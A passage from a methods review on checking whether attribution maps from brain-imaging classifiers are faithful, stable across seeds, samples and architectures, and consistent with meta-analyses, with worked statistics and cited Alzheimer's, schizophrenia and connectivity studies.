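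4. **Try the method on a known signal.** Researchers train the same architecture on their own scans to predict something with a known location, and check whether the method finds it. A corrected regional measurement is the most realistic target, but a small sample may not be enough to learn it. An artificial lesion added to half the scans is easier to learn, although a method that finds an obvious lesion may still miss subtle thinning.
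5. **Remove or retain features and retrain, if the question is about the data.** ROAR and RAR take the most computing time and cannot establish faithfulness, so they are optional here.

If two methods pass the second and fourth tests but disagree about a region, occluding that region should decide between them. If occlusion is inconclusive, the paper should show both maps and make no claim about that region.

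## Measuring stability across random seeds, samples and architectures

An attribution map that passes the faithfulness tests describes only one trained network. Training from different random weights, on different patients or with another architecture might have produced a different map. To test stability, researchers make these changes and compare the maps.

### What to change

It is best to change one thing at a time, because each change tests a different part of the study.

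| What changes | What it tests | What a very different map would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | The optimiser | The map depends on which of several solutions training happened to reach |
| Participants | The data | The sample is too small or too mixed to settle the map |
| Preprocessing | The pipeline | The map depends on how software prepared the scans |
| Architecture | The modelling choice | Different networks solve the problem in different ways |

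The seed test is for neural networks and other models that can reach different solutions from different starting values. Ridge regression, a linear method that penalises squared weights, has a single best set of weights, so retraining it on the same people gives the same map.

Preprocessing can also change the maps, though it is easy to forget. Skull-stripping alone changed Tinauer and colleagues' Alzheimer's maps almost completely. Some public collections, including the autism data, offer the same scans processed by several pipelines, which makes it easy to compare maps across them.

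Agreement between attribution methods does not show whether an explanation would change if the model were retrained. Rahman, Orka and colleagues (2026), in *MAC-Net*, report that Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and input times gradient agreed closely about a network that predicts cognitive scores. However, all three methods explained the same trained networks, and with a shared baseline of zero they would give identical maps for any linear model.

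### Why cross-validation folds look alike

Many studies compare the maps from different cross-validation folds, because the networks for each fold are already trained. With 100 people and five folds, each training set contains 80 people, and any two training sets share 60 of them, or three quarters. For k folds the shared fraction is (k − 2)/(k − 1), so with ten folds it is 89%.

Because of this overlap, a study can report a high correlation between the weights from different folds even when its features are pure noise. If the classifier weights each noise feature by its group difference, the weights from two training sets have an expected correlation equal to the fraction of people the sets share, which is 0.75 for five folds and 0.89 for ten.

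*Machine learning prediction of cognition from functional connectivity* (Tian and Zalesky, 2021) compared ridge regression weights in real data. Weights from overlapping training sets agreed at above 0.98, on a scale where 1 means identical, but weights from two separate groups of people agreed at below 0.3 for the same cognitive scores. Researchers still use folds to measure stability, as in *Task-guided generative adversarial networks for synthesizing and augmenting structural connectivity matrices*.

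The better test is to split the participants into two halves, train a classifier on each and compare the two maps, then repeat this with many random splits. Relatives belong in the same half, and *Longer scans boost prediction and cut costs in brain-wide association studies* likewise kept siblings together. Keeping each hospital's participants together as well makes the test harder, because the maps then have to agree across different scanners. Each classifier learns from only half the data, however, so the test somewhat underestimates the stability of a map made from all participants.

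### Three measures of similarity

Before comparing maps, researchers usually average each one within the regions of an atlas, because a voxel-by-voxel comparison penalises small shifts in position that don't matter.

**Rank correlation** compares the order of all the regions:

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of regions and dᵢ is the difference between region i's ranks in the two maps. If five regions rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 in one map and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 in the other, the squared differences sum to 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Every region counts equally, so ρ can be high because the two maps give similar ranks to the many regions that hardly matter.

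**Top-k overlap** compares only the regions a paper would report:

overlap = (number of regions in both top-k lists) / k

Two random lists of k regions, each drawn from the same n regions, share k²/n regions on average. For the top 10 of 116 regions, that is 100/116, or 0.86. Random lists of this size share three or more regions about 4% of the time and four or more about 0.5% of the time, so an overlap of 4 out of 10 is well above chance, but it still means that most of the list changed. Some papers instead report intersection over union, which is the number of shared regions divided by the number of distinct regions across both lists. This gives lower values. For example, if two lists of ten share six regions, the overlap is 60% but the intersection over union is 6/14, or 43%.

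**Intraclass correlation (ICC)** also takes the size of the scores into account. Tian and Zalesky used this version:

ICC = (1/(N s²)) Σ (aᵢ − m)(bᵢ − m)

The two maps' scores for feature i are aᵢ and bᵢ, N is the number of features, and m and s² are the mean and variance of both maps' pooled scores. If one map is exactly double the other and both average zero, the ordinary correlation is 1 but the ICC is 0.8. Tian and Zalesky first rescaled the maps to the same mean and variance, which makes the ICC equal to the ordinary correlation. A paper that reports an ICC should therefore state whether it rescaled the maps this way.

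The formula for random lists assumes that every region is equally likely to appear. But attribution methods favour some regions, such as large ones or those with sharp edges, regardless of what the network has learned. Retraining the classifier on shuffled diagnoses with several seeds and measuring how similar the resulting maps are gives a more realistic chance level.

### How many seeds to run

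If single maps have an average correlation of r with one another, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of n maps:

R = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

R is the expected correlation between this average and the average of another n maps. With r = 0.3 and n = 10, R is 3/3.7, or 0.81.

| Correlation between single maps | Average of 5 | Average of 10 | Average of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
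| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

Ten seeds is a sensible default. Averaging ten maps gives a fairly reliable result even when single maps agree poorly, and running another ten doubles the computing time but improves reliability less than the first ten did. Ten runs will also probably reveal an alternative solution if there is one. If a quarter of all runs converge on a different set of regions, the chance of seeing none of those runs is 42% with three seeds and 6% with ten. When single maps correlate at 0.1, it takes 36 runs to reach a reliability of 0.8, and by then the more useful finding is that the network has no consistent way of making the diagnosis.

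If all ten networks were trained on the same patients, the 0.81 figure applies to networks trained on those patients with new seeds. Averaging over seeds cannot remove the peculiarities of that sample.

### Retraining Alzheimer's classifiers

Eitel and Ritter (2019), in *Testing the robustness of attribution methods for convolutional neural networks*, trained the same network ten times on structural MRI from people with Alzheimer's disease and healthy controls. They had 969 scans from 344 people and kept 30 people from each group for testing. Only the starting weights and the order of the data changed between runs. Balanced accuracy averaged 87% but ranged from 83% to 90%, so a study with a single run could have reported either figure. The guided backpropagation maps highlighted the hippocampus in some runs but not in others.

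They then listed the ten highest-scoring brain regions for each run and measured how much the lists overlapped. They ranked the regions in three ways: by total attribution, by attribution relative to region size, and by the ratio of patients' attribution to controls'.

| Attribution method | Total | Relative to size | Patients relative to controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 73% | 69% | 46% |
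| Guided backpropagation | 97% | 81% | 69% |
| LRP | 97% | 88% | 78% |
| Occlusion | 85% | 74% | 68% |

The figures in the first column are high mainly because large structures, such as the cerebral white matter and the cerebellum, collect the most attribution in every run. The last column is closest to what biomarker researchers want to know, and every method is least stable there. The true figures are probably a little lower, because the published averages appear to include each run's perfect overlap with itself. All twelve are exact multiples of 0.2%, as they would be with these self-comparisons included, whereas averages over the 45 distinct pairs of runs would be multiples of 0.22%. Without the self-comparisons, 46% would become 40%.

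Thibeau-Sutre, Colliot and colleagues (2019), in *Visualization approach to assess the robustness of neural networks*, separated the effect of the seed from that of the data. They used grey matter maps and, for each trained network, searched for the smallest area in which restoring lost grey matter would make the network classify patients as healthy. They compared these areas region by region, on a scale from 0 (no regions in common) to 1 (the same distribution over regions).

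| Comparison | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Same network, same patient scanned at different times | 0.94 |
| Same network, different patients | 0.80 |
| Networks with different seeds, same training data | 0.69 |
| Networks with different seeds, different folds | 0.65 |

Changing the seed alone changed the explanations nearly as much as changing the seed and the fold together. This is partly because the folds shared most of their participants, so the comparison probably understates the effect of the sample. Explanations also differed more between two retrained networks than between two patients in the same network, although that comparison is rough because the settings for single patients were stricter than those for groups.

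The networks did agree on some regions. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues listed the five most important regions for the network from each of the five folds, and every list included at least one hippocampus and one parahippocampal gyrus, the cortex next to it. The fusiform gyrus appeared in four lists and the amygdala in three, while the putamen, pallidum, thalamus and inferior temporal gyrus each appeared in only one. Counts like these are more useful than a single similarity score because they show which regions recur across networks. A paper based on one of these networks might have reported the putamen as a biomarker, even though it was missing from the other four lists.

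### Connectivity weights in new samples

Functional connectivity has many more features and weaker effects. Tian and Zalesky predicted three cognitive scores from 70,500 connections in healthy young adults. They repeatedly drew random samples of 400 unrelated people and split each sample into halves of 200. Predicted and actual scores correlated modestly, at up to about 0.3. The ICC between the two halves' weights was 0.11 to 0.15 for ridge regression and 0.01 to 0.04 for lasso, which penalises absolute weights and keeps only a few connections. Refitting either model on the same people gave ICCs above 0.99, so changing only the random seed would not have revealed this instability.

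Noisy measurements cannot fully explain the low reliability, because ridge weights for predicting sex from the same connections had an ICC of 0.34, which is still low but more than twice as high as for cognitive ability. Sex has a stronger and more consistent relation to connectivity than cognitive ability does. Doubling the sample improved reliability only modestly. Using coarser features helped more. With 15 brain components instead of 300, the ICC for cognition rose from below 0.1 to above 0.3, but predictions became 9% to 45% less accurate.

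Chen, Ooi and colleagues (2023), in *Relationship between prediction accuracy and feature importance reliability*, replied with a much larger sample of 5,260 children. They predicted 36 measures of cognition, personality and mental health, and compared halves of about 2,630 children in 126 splits, with different research sites in each half. These are the averages for kernel ridge regression, which predicts a person's score from people with similar connectivity.

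| Domain | Prediction accuracy (correlation) | ICC, raw weights | ICC, Haufe-transformed weights | ICC, each connection tested alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognition | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Personality | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Mental health | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.25 |

The raw weights were unreliable even with thousands of participants. The Haufe transformation, which multiplies the weights by the covariance of the data, made them much more reliable. Transformed weights from 200 children were more reliable than raw weights from 2,630. We would expect this if many connections are redundant, because the transformed map doesn't depend on how a model divides the weight among them.

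The two studies therefore disagree less than they seem to. Tian and Zalesky also found that the transformation raised the average ICC, to between 0.18 and 0.39 depending on the score and model, but the results varied more across splits. For ridge regression and fluid intelligence, the standard deviation across splits rose from 0.04 to 0.25.

A likely reason is that the transformation makes every map more like whatever the connections have in common. Suppose 100 connections all respond to a shared influence, such as head movement, which raises half of them, lowers the other half, and accounts for half of each connection's variance. Two classifiers with unrelated random weights have raw maps that correlate at about zero, but their transformed maps will usually correlate above 0.9 or below −0.9 because both mostly reflect the shared influence. Either sign is equally likely, so these correlations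 cancel out when averaged over many splits, and chance cannot explain an average of 0.75. But if the shared influence is even slightly related to the outcome, the sign stops varying and the whole pattern becomes stable. Anyone who reports a stable transformed map should therefore check whether it resembles the map for head movement.

Chen and colleagues also found that the better a model predicted a measure, the more reliable its map tended to be. For kernel ridge regression, the correlation between accuracy and reliability across the 36 measures was 0.78 for transformed weights and 0.97 for raw weights. A psychiatric classifier that barely beats chance will therefore probably have an unstable map. But neither study predicted a diagnosis, and Tian and Zalesky warn that their conclusions may not apply to clinical models. Most clinical studies have samples closer in size to Tian and Zalesky's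 than to Chen and colleagues', so the only safe way to judge a map's reliability is to check it with split-half tests on the study's own patients.

### Different architectures and different studies

A network can produce the same map for every seed even when other networks produce different maps. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-identifiability of explanations from model behavior in deep networks*, studied this with images rather than brain scans. They took six networks pretrained on other images and trained them to predict how authentic people had judged 1,367 AI-generated images to be. They trained each network ten times with different seeds and data splits.

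Grad-CAM maps of the same picture had average correlations of 0.78 to 0.99 within an architecture. Agreement between architectures was generally weak. For maps made by masking small patches of the picture, the correlation was near zero for every pair of architectures except VGG16 and VGG19, two closely related networks whose maps correlated at 0.35. Networks with similar accuracy still highlighted different parts of the same picture.

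The stability within architectures is less impressive than it looks. Re Depaolini and Hasson froze the main part of each network and trained only the last few layers, so every run used the same visual features. A network trained from scratch on brain scans can vary far more between runs. Grad-CAM maps are also smooth, which raises the correlations between them. Average intersection over union for the top 5% of pixels, a stricter measure, ranged from 0.41 to 0.81.

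The disagreement between architectures probably carries over to brain scans, as the schizophrenia maps of Jelitzki and colleagues suggest. Testing only one architecture would not reveal this disagreement, so it is worth training at least one other that works quite differently, such as a linear model on regional volumes alongside a convolutional network on whole scans.

Published studies differ in random seeds, samples and architectures all at once. *Discovering robust biomarkers of psychiatric disorders from resting-state functional MRI* (Chan, Girish and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 65 studies of autism, schizophrenia, depression and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. The studies used graph neural networks, which treat brain regions as nodes and the connections between them as links. Most reported good accuracy, but the highlighted features varied greatly between studies of the same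 disorder, and only a small set of regions recurred.

These studies differed in architecture, attribution method and much else, so the review cannot show which differences caused the disagreement. The regions that did recur should also be interpreted cautiously, because most of the studies of each disorder drew on the same source of data. Ten papers that agree about a region may be ten analyses of the same patients, with the same confounds.

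### Whether a stable map is a valid one

A map can recur across runs without showing anything real. Eitel and Ritter come close to treating stability as evidence of validity when they call attribution methods that give similar maps across runs "highly preferable". Their two most stable methods were LRP and guided backpropagation, but LRP often highlighted the wrong part of the brain in the tests with known locations. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues cite earlier work in which guided backpropagation gave the same result for a trained network and a randomised one, and a method that ignores the network will give the same map after retraining.

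Stable explanations can also reflect confounds. If patients move more than controls in every hospital, that difference will be present whichever seed or half of the sample is used. In the authenticity study, the two VGG networks had among the most stable maps, with correlations of 0.99 between runs, but they predicted authenticity almost entirely through picture quality, which people's authenticity ratings closely followed. Once Re Depaolini and Hasson removed the effect of quality, the correlation between the networks' predictions and the authenticity ratings fell to between 0.01 and 0.03.

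Chen and colleagues give the general argument as an equation. For a single feature, let t be its true importance, f the importance estimated from one sample, and f̄ the average estimate over all possible samples. Then

average of (t − f)² = (t − f̄)² + average of (f − f̄)²

The left side is the expected error. A stability test measures only the last term, the variation between samples, and cannot detect the middle term, the squared bias. Suppose a region has nothing to do with the disorder, so t = 0, but a scanner difference gives it an average importance of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The expected error is then 0.25 + 0.01. Ten times as many participants would reduce the 0.01 to about 0.001 but leave the 0.25 unchanged, so the map would become more stable with the same bias.

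The equation also shows why stability is still necessary. If maps vary widely between samples, the map from any one sample has a large expected error, even if the average over many samples would be right. A group-level map that changes with the sample is therefore poor evidence about a disorder. It may, however, accurately describe its own network, because when two regions are redundant, one network can rely on the first and another on the second. Occluding the highlighted regions in each network would show whether this has happened.

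### When to average maps

Averaging maps helps when each one is a common pattern plus unrelated errors, as the Spearman-Brown formula assumes. It can mislead when training reaches several distinct solutions. If five networks use only the hippocampus and five use only the insula, the average gives each region half the importance, which is wrong as an account of how any of the ten networks makes its decisions. The average may still be an improvement over the individual maps for studying the disorder, since both regions carry information about it.

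Averaging explanation maps across networks is more dangerous when some of the networks rely on an artefact. Suppose seven networks use the hippocampus and three use the outline left by skull-stripping. The average map shows a bright hippocampus and a fainter rim. A reader could easily dismiss the rim as noise, but three of the ten classifiers depend on it completely and may fail on scans prepared with other software.

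The average correlation between maps doesn't show whether the runs fall into groups. If ten maps form two groups of five, with correlations of 0.7 within each group and zero between them, the average over all 45 pairs is 0.31, almost the same as for ten maps that all correlate at 0.3. Researchers should therefore look at the full table of pairwise correlations before averaging. They should show a separate map for each group they find, and check whether the groups differ in accuracy at a new site.

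If the runs don't separate into groups, it makes sense to average the networks' scores as well as their maps and treat the combined network as the classifier. The averaged map then describes this classifier, because the gradient of an average score is the average of the gradients. The same holds for Integrated Gradients with a fixed baseline and for SHAP. Researchers can also test the averaged map by occlusion. Averaging may improve accuracy too. In the authenticity study, the average prediction of all 60 networks correlated at 0.73 with people's ratings, compared with 0.64 for the best single architecture.

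## Comparing the map with meta-analyses

A faithful and stable map might still show nothing about the disorder, so the next check compares it with evidence from other patients. A meta-analysis is a better reference than a single earlier paper, because an author can pick a paper that fits the map.

### Three kinds of reference map

Activation likelihood estimation (ALE) starts from coordinates. Papers that compare patients with controls voxel by voxel usually publish a table of peaks, the points where the groups differed most. Müller, Cieslik and colleagues (2017), in *Altered Brain Activity in Unipolar Depression Revisited*, set out how ALE combines these tables:

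1. Researchers collect the peaks from every experiment and convert them to one coordinate system.
2. They replace each peak with a three-dimensional bell curve, because its exact location is uncertain.
3. They combine the curves into one score per voxel and keep the voxels that score higher than they would if the experiments' peaks were scattered at random.

*Neural Correlates of Repetition Priming*, a meta-analysis of memory experiments, describes the arithmetic. The number of participants determines the width of the bell curve, so a large experiment gets a narrow one. The curves from experiment i give each voxel a value Mᵢ, which is roughly the probability that the experiment has a finding there. The ALE score is the probability that at least one experiment does:

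ALE = 1 − (1 − M₁)(1 − M₂)…(1 − Mₙ)

If three experiments have values of 0.02, 0.03 and 0 at a voxel, its score is 1 − 0.98 × 0.97 × 1, or 0.049. ALE also works for structural scans, using peaks of grey matter loss. A high score means that many studies reported a peak nearby, not that the difference there is large. A study that found no difference adds nothing to the map.

The second kind of reference pools effect sizes. ENIGMA, an international consortium of brain imaging centres, has each centre measure the same regions with the same software. For every region, a centre calculates the difference between the patients' and controls' averages, divided by the standard deviation. ENIGMA then averages these effect sizes, dₛ, across centres:

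pooled d = Σ wₛdₛ / Σ wₛ

The weight wₛ is larger for centres with more precise estimates. In the simplest version, it is 1 divided by the variance of the estimate. If a small centre finds −0.6 with a variance of 0.04 and a larger one finds −0.2 with a variance of 0.01, the weights are 25 and 100 and the pooled effect is −0.28. Every region gets a value, including those with no difference, so the result ranks all regions rather than only listing peaks.

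The third option, Neurosynth, automatically extracts coordinates and word counts from thousands of articles. Its map for a word such as "pain" shows where articles that often use the word report activity more frequently than other articles do. A related tool, NeuroQuery, predicts a map from a phrase. Thomas, Ré and Poldrack (2023) report in *Benchmarking explanation methods for mental state decoding with deep learning models* that it draws on 7,547 terms and 13,459 publications. They found that it could not properly separate left-hand from right-hand movements, so they used one map for both.

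Term-based maps suit classifiers that identify what a person is doing or perceiving, but are much less suitable for diagnostic classifiers. Articles that often use the word "schizophrenia" report many results besides differences between patients and controls, including normal responses to the task used. Munroe and colleagues describe several functional MRI studies that used Neurosynth in reverse, submitting the attribution map and comparing the associated keywords it returned with the literature. This is a weak test because keywords such as "memory" or "attention" fit almost any psychiatric disorder.

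| Classifier's input | Suitable reference | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Whole structural scans | ALE map of grey matter loss in the disorder | Includes only published peaks |
| Regional volumes or thicknesses | ENIGMA effect sizes | Tied to one atlas and one processing method |
| Brain activity during a task | ALE map for similar tasks in the same disorder, or a term-based map if the classifier identifies tasks | Results depend on the choice of tasks or words |
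| Functional connectivity | Pooled connectivity differences, by region or network | Rarely lists individual connections |
| EEG | Pooled effect sizes for the same frequency band and electrodes | Can't use maps made of brain coordinates |

For a connectivity classifier, researchers usually have to add up the attributions of all the connections to each region before they can compare the map with a meta-analysis. This loses information, because a region can have a high total from one important connection or from a hundred trivial ones.

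### Decisions to make before seeing the overlap

The reference meta-analysis should not include people whose scans were used to train the classifier. Many published studies of Alzheimer's disease use the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), and many autism studies use ABIDE. If the classifier and half of the pooled studies used the same scans, their maps will tend to agree even on chance patterns in that sample. In an ALE meta-analysis, researchers can remove those studies from the list of coordinates and recalculate the map, but if the meta-analysis pooled effect sizes, they need the results for each centre.

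The patients in the meta-analysis should also be comparable to those the classifier is meant for. A map of established dementia is a poor reference for a classifier of early memory problems, and a map based on adults may not apply to children.

For most purposes, it is best to compare the absolute values of effect sizes and attributions, because their signs can have different meanings. A shrunken hippocampus, for example, has a negative effect size in ENIGMA but a positive attribution, because it pushes a classifier towards "patient". Correlating the signed values directly would make perfect agreement appear as a correlation of −1.

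Researchers must then decide how much to smooth the map and which voxels to count as highlighted. A sensible choice is to match the smoothness of the reference and keep as many voxels as it contains. They should write down these settings before calculating any overlap, since the settings can greatly change the result.

### A worked example of overlap

The Dice coefficient measures the overlap between two sets of voxels:

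Dice = 2 × shared voxels / (voxels in map A + voxels in map B)

It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical sets. Some papers call the same quantity the F1 score.

Suppose an attribution map highlights 1,000 voxels, the reference contains 800, and they share 450. The Dice coefficient is 900/1,800, or 0.50. If the 1,000 voxels were scattered at random over a brain of 20,000 voxels, they would cover 5% of the reference on average. That is 40 voxels, which gives a Dice coefficient of 80/1,800, or about 0.04.

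The 20,000 voxels should include only those where both maps could have had a result. If the classifier and the pooled studies covered only grey matter, and grey matter fills 10,000 of the 20,000 voxels, the overlap expected by chance doubles to 80 voxels, a Dice of 0.09.

Dice also depends on the sizes of the maps. If they contain 1,000 and 800 voxels, it can't exceed 0.89, even if one map lies entirely inside the other. If they contain 100 and 800, the limit is 0.22. A small map that lies entirely within the reference can therefore score worse than a large one that only partly overlaps it.

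Reporting the two parts of the score separately helps. In the example, 45% of the highlighted voxels lie in the reference, and the map covers 56% of the reference. The first figure matters more for a biomarker claim, because the other 55% of the highlighted voxels are in places that the pooled studies did not link to the disorder.

When the reference gives every region a value, as ENIGMA does, a rank correlation between the two sets of regional values is better than Dice because it needs no threshold.

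### Why smooth maps need a stricter null

The chance figure of 0.04 assumes that each voxel is placed independently. Real maps consist of blobs, because neighbouring voxels have similar values and researchers smooth their images. Blobs make the overlap between unrelated maps vary much more, although the average overlap stays the same.

Suppose both maps in the example consist of compact clumps of 100 voxels. The brain then has 200 places for a clump. The attribution map fills 10 of them and the reference map fills 8.

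| Overlap by chance | Single voxels | Clumps of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 40 voxels | 40 voxels |
| Standard deviation | 6 voxels | 61 voxels |
| Probability of 100 or more | Practically zero | 34% |
| Probability of 200 or more | Practically zero | 5% |

For scattered voxels, an overlap of 100 voxels would be ten standard deviations above chance. When the voxels form clumps, about a third of unrelated pairs overlap that much. The overlap of 450 voxels would still be very unlikely, but many published overlaps are smaller, and real clumps can be larger and come in symmetrical pairs.

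The same applies to correlations. With 68 independent regions, chance correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.12, so a correlation of 0.4 is convincing. If the regions are so similar that they carry only as much information as 15 independent ones, the standard deviation is 0.27, so a correlation of 0.4 is unremarkable.

A spatial null model replaces these rough calculations with random maps that are as smooth as the real one. The researchers compare each random map with the reference, just as they did with the real map. If 30 of 1,000 random maps match the reference at least as well as the real one does, the p-value is (30 + 1)/(1,000 + 1), or about 0.03.

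The spin test is one of two common ways to make the random maps. It inflates the surface of the cortex into a sphere, rotates the map by a random angle and projects it back, so the pattern keeps its shape but lands in a different place. The test works only for the cortical surface, so it leaves out the hippocampus, amygdala and other deep structures, which are often the ones of interest. Rotation also moves part of the map onto the area where the two hemispheres join, which has no cortex and therefore no data.

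The software package BrainSMASH works for deep structures too because it needs only the distances between voxels or regions. It measures the map's variogram, a curve showing how the difference between two values grows with the distance between them. It then shuffles the values, smooths the shuffled map by various amounts and keeps the version whose variogram best matches that of the original map. The cortex and the deep structures often differ in smoothness, so it is safer to make the random maps separately for each.

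Whichever method they use, researchers must repeat every analysis choice on the random maps. If they tried 20 thresholds on the real map and reported the best result, they need to try the same 20 on each random map and keep its best result.

### Alzheimer's maps and 77 pooled studies

In *Deep neural network heatmaps capture Alzheimer's disease patterns* (2022), Wang and colleagues applied this kind of comparison to a clinical classifier. They trained convolutional networks with five different architectures on 502 structural scans from ADNI, 250 from people with Alzheimer's disease and 252 from healthy controls. The best network reached 87% accuracy in five-fold cross-validation. Their reference was an ALE map built from 773 locations of grey matter loss reported in 77 studies that did not use ADNI.

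They compared three attribution methods and the weights of a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier. One method, Guided Grad-CAM, sharpens a Grad-CAM map by multiplying it by a guided backpropagation map.

| Map | Best Dice with the meta-analysis |
|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.550 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.540 |
| LRP | 0.502 |
| Linear SVM weights | 0.479 |

Each figure is the best result from 850 combinations of smoothing and threshold. Raw attribution maps range from fine speckle to broad patches, while an ALE map is always smooth, so any single setting could favour one method. Using each method's best setting makes the comparison between methods fairer.

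However, it does not show how much better than chance any of them did. The settings were chosen by looking at the reference, so the best Dice overestimates the agreement. The main text reports no test against random maps, with or without the same search over settings.

If the reference is large, a threshold search can produce a respectable Dice even from a map of pure noise. When the reference covers a fraction p of the brain, a map that highlights every voxel has a Dice of 2p/(1 + p), which is the best that any threshold can achieve on average for noise. This baseline is only 0.10 if p is 5%, but 0.40 if p is 25%, and noise smoothed into large blobs will sometimes exceed it. Readers of any such study should therefore calculate the baseline before judging a Dice of 0.5 to be good.

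The ranking of the methods is also uncertain. Integrated Gradients and Guided Grad-CAM differ by 0.01, and another random seed could easily reverse their order. The result for the linear model depended heavily on how the researchers drew its map. In *Quantifying Deep Learning Interpretability in Alzheimer's Disease Research*, Wang, Honnorat and colleagues (2025) reported the same three figures for the networks but 0.363 for the SVM, using activation patterns (weights after the Haufe transformation) instead of raw weights.

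That drop is surprising, because activation patterns resemble a map of group differences, which is what the 77 studies measured. One possible reason is that Alzheimer's disease shrinks much of the brain, so the activation pattern may have been widespread while the reference contained only the places where peaks cluster. Wang and colleagues suggest that networks outperformed the SVM because deep features are more meaningful. But the change from 0.479 to 0.363 is larger than the gap between the SVM weights and any of the networks, so differences in how the maps were made could explain the result at least as well.

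The study does show that all these maps could be made to overlap substantially with the meta-analysis. This is a fairly easy test for Alzheimer's disease, since the atrophy is large and well documented.

### Comparing with networks that learned something else

Leonardsen, Persson and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing personalized characterizations of structural brain aberrations in patients with dementia*, added the controls that this comparison needs. They trained networks on 854 people with dementia and 854 healthy people matched for site, age and sex, and reached an AUC of 0.908. They averaged the LRP maps of the correctly classified patients and compared the result with an ALE map. As controls, they repeated the comparison with three pipelines that should have had no particular relation to dementia.

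Their measure was normalised cross-correlation, which is 1 when two maps have the same pattern.

| Source of the LRP map | Correlation with the dementia meta-analysis |
|---|---|
| Network trained to detect dementia | 0.64 |
| Network trained to detect sex | 0.41 |
| Network with random weights | 0.40 |
| Random images | 0.12 |

A network that had learned nothing reached 0.40. Most of the agreement therefore came from features that any LRP map of a brain scan shares with the reference, such as the shape of the brain and the locations of strong edges. A network trained to recognise sex scored practically the same, while the network trained to recognise dementia scored 0.24 higher, at 0.64. Only that increase is evidence that the dementia network found something relevant.

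Leonardsen and colleagues also avoided choosing a single threshold by calculating the Dice overlap over a range of thresholds, keeping fewer and fewer voxels. The overlap of the three control maps fell steadily, while that of the dementia map levelled off, which means its strongest highlights were in the right areas.

Control networks and spatial null models test different things. A spatial null shows whether a map overlaps with the reference more than equally smooth maps placed at random. A network with random weights could pass that test, because its map follows the anatomy, as does the meta-analysis. Researchers should therefore use both methods, with ten or more random networks to show how much the result varies. A network trained on shuffled diagnoses is an even better control, because it has learned to use these scans but not to recognise the disorder.

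For dementia, a network trained to estimate age would also be a useful comparison. Normal ageing shrinks some of the regions that dementia affects, so a classifier that mainly detects age might agree quite well with the reference. Leonardsen and colleagues matched their groups for age, which makes this unlikely in their study, but many studies don't match so carefully.

Meta-analyses can also show whether the map is specific to the disorder. If a map from a schizophrenia classifier matches meta-analyses of bipolar disorder and depression as well as it matches those of schizophrenia, it may reflect something that psychiatric patients share, such as medication, smoking or poor sleep.

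### When faithful maps agree less

Thomas, Ré and Poldrack tested whether agreement with a meta-analysis is a good way to choose between attribution methods. They used networks that identify a person's mental state from functional MRI. One network distinguished physical pain from the distress of social rejection, another distinguished movements of the hands, feet and tongue, and a third distinguished pictures of bodies, faces, places and tools. They trained each network with ten random seeds, and average accuracy on new people was 89%, 96% and 78%, respectively.

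For each of nine attribution methods, they measured agreement with other evidence about the brain, and faithfulness. To measure agreement, they compared each method's map with a NeuroQuery map and with a conventional voxel-by-voxel analysis of the same scans. They used mutual information, which measures how much knowing a voxel's value in one map helps to predict its value in the other. Ordinary correlations gave the same pattern. To measure faithfulness, they set the most highly ranked voxels to zero, from a few up to half the brain, and recorded how many they had to remove before accuracy fell to chance.

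The methods that agreed better with the other evidence did worse on the faithfulness test. These were the gradient, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, a version of SHAP based on DeepLIFT, LRP and input times gradient were more faithful but agreed less with the other evidence.

Thomas and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. A mental state usually changes the activity of large clusters of voxels, and a network needs only some of them to identify the state. In the faces condition, nearly all the methods highlighted the fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces. The conventional analysis also found activity in parts of the temporal and parietal lobes, which most of the faithful maps left out. The maps were right to omit those areas if the network didn't use them.

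The effect can be large. Suppose the disorder affects 1,000 voxels, the reference shows exactly those, and the classifier uses 300 of them.

| Map | Highlighted voxels | In the reference | Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 300 | 300 | 0.46 |
| Unfaithful | 1,200 | 900 | 0.82 |

The unfaithful map has 300 highlights in healthy tissue and 600 in voxels that the classifier ignores, yet it scores far better.

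The faithfulness result needs some caution because the test favors methods that measure contributions over those that measure sensitivity. For a linear model, input times gradient calculates exactly how much the score changes when a voxel is set to zero. SmoothGrad, which did poorly here, located known signals in structural scans better than LRP or Grad-CAM. The safer conclusion is that a method can have either agreement or faithfulness without the other.

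Published rankings of attribution methods by agreement also contradict each other. Integrated Gradients ranked above Guided Grad-CAM in the Alzheimer's comparison but below it in the study of mental states. Agreement alone cannot rank attribution methods, because it also depends on the data, the reference and how much of the affected tissue the network uses.

Thomas and colleagues recommend choosing an explanation method by purpose. They suggest methods such as DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients for understanding the network, and guided backpropagation or the plain gradient for learning about the brain, with the network only as a tool. The second recommendation is hard to apply to biomarkers. If researchers choose a method because its maps usually match what is already known, a match in their own study is weak evidence that the classifier found the known pattern. A conventional group comparison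 would show the affected regions more directly, and Thomas and colleagues advise checking whether a simpler model would be enough.

Choosing a classifier because its map agrees with the meta-analysis creates the same problem. Li, Gu and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-site fMRI Analysis Using Privacy-preserving Federated Learning and Domain Adaptation*, propose judging autism classifiers by the biomarkers they detect as well as by accuracy. This is a reasonable way to reject implausible models. But if a team trains ten classifiers and publishes the one whose map best matches the meta-analysis, the match no longer counts as independent support. The team would need a second reference that it didn't use to choose the classifier.

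### How good the reference is

Nearly all meta-analyses pool univariate results, from studies that tested each voxel or region separately. A classifier combines voxels or regions, so its map can disagree with the meta-analysis even if the classifier, the map and the meta-analysis are all correct. This can happen when some voxels or regions are redundant, act as suppressors, or are informative only together.

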